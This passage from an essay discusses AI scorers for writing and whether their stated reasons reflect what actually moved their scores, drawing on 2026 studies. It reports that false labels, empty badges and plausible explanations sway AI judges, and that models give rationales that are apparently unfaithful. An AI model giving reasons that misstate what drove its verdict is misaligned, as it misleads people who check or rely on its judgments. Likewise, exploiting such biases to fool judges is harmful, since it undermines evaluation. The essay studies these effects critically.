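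Other tests mostly favour ordinary scorers for writing. In *RMGAP* (2026), an ordinary scorer chose correctly on 67.7% of writing tasks, compared with 62.4% for a model that generates its verdict as text. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that most of the best scorers for long texts were ordinary ones. Models that generate text led only on mathematical reasoning, where they scored above 90% and most ordinary scorers scored about 70%.

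Reasons may help more in mathematics because each step of a proof supports the next. Saying that a story has a tidy plot, natural dialogue and a surprising ending doesn't lead to a verdict in that way, just as a list of tasty ingredients doesn't show that a dish is good. This explanation fits Kant's view, but the evidence doesn't establish it. The reasons from GPT-4.1 may simply have been poor ones to learn from. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses critiques written by people instead, which might teach a scorer more. Even so, the scorer would learn how people explain their verdicts, and as Ruth's case suggests, people may not know what moved them.

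### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its decision. An explanation can be sensible, well written and unfaithful.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this by asking language models to compare two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older kind of program that copies out important sentences. The texts stayed the same, but the summaries were sometimes unlabelled, sometimes labelled correctly with the program that produced them, and sometimes labelled the wrong way round. In another version, a summary carried an impressive but meaningless badge. A judge that relied on the texts should have given the same verdict and much the same reasons each time.

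Using 1,000 summaries, Tapwal and colleagues found that false labels and empty badges substantially affected the judges' answers. They also measured whether the judges' reasons moved towards a false label when the verdict stayed the same. People's reasons can shift in this way too. If Ruth reads that her tiles are valuable, she may sincerely start to praise the glaze. The researchers reduced the effect by making the model write notes on each summary, with quotations, before it stated any preference. The model then had to score the summaries from those notes without changing the notes.

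An explanation can leave out a cause without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. That seems right, since Ruth can truthfully say that she admires the word order in Sonnet 73 without mentioning that a friend recommended the poem. But if she claims to speak for everyone, the influence she leaves out may determine whether that claim is justified.

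*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a more practical test. A second language model sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts how the first model will answer a related question, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. A good explanation should improve the prediction.

A scorer's rationale for a poem should also help us predict its scores. If the rationale cites the word order in Sonnet 73 as a strength, the score should fall for the reordered line from Daniel's test. If the score doesn't change, the word order didn't affect it.

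### What to do with a scorer's reasons

One view is that we should treat a scorer's reasons as we treat a critic's, as directions to look again. Suppose a scorer gives Daniel's story a 4, and the rationale includes the claim that the second paragraph repeats the first. Daniel can reread the two paragraphs and check. If they do repeat each other, he has learned something about his story, even if the reason was unfaithful because the repetition didn't affect the score.

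A faithful reason can also be useless. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which is about explanations of denied requests, points out that if a denial has several independent grounds, fixing only the one cited doesn't change the outcome. If Daniel's story has a repetitive opening and a dull ending, each enough for a 4, he could rewrite the opening as advised and get another 4.

The opposing view is that people won't look again, because the reasons already sound good enough. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) gives some evidence for this, though its judges were 14 models, not people. The judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when a plain, plausible explanation accompanied them. Explanations designed to persuade lowered the rate by 12.5 points, so the effect didn't require any attempt to persuade. Once an explanation was added,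 the judges also accepted 36 to 39% of the answers they had called definitely incorrect without one. They accepted only 10% when the added text offered no support for the answer.

These answers were right or wrong, so the researchers could count the mistakes. A story has no answer key, so a reader would find it harder to notice that a rationale had misled her. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, discuss a case in which ChatGPT wrote a first-person account of why Douglas Hofstadter wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter thought parts of it might seem convincing at first, but he found it vague and wrong, and he gave his real reasons. He could do this because he remembered writing the book. Nobody can check the scorer's rationale in this way, because nobody remembers reaching its verdict.

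Both views seem right, but about different tasks. A writer who wants to improve a story doesn't much need to know why the score was low, as long as the rationale leads her to a passage worth rereading and she decides for herself what is wrong with it. Someone checking the scorer needs to know what moved the score, and here the sceptics have the better case. The checker should reach her own verdict before she reads the rationale. Then she should change only the feature that the rationale mentions and score the text again. She should also try changing features that the rationale doesn't mention, which is harder because she has to think of them herself.

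Suppose the scorer gives print B a 7, and the rationale praises the drawing's confident lines. A person who then looks at the lines will find that they are fairly confident, but she will be seeing them in gold.
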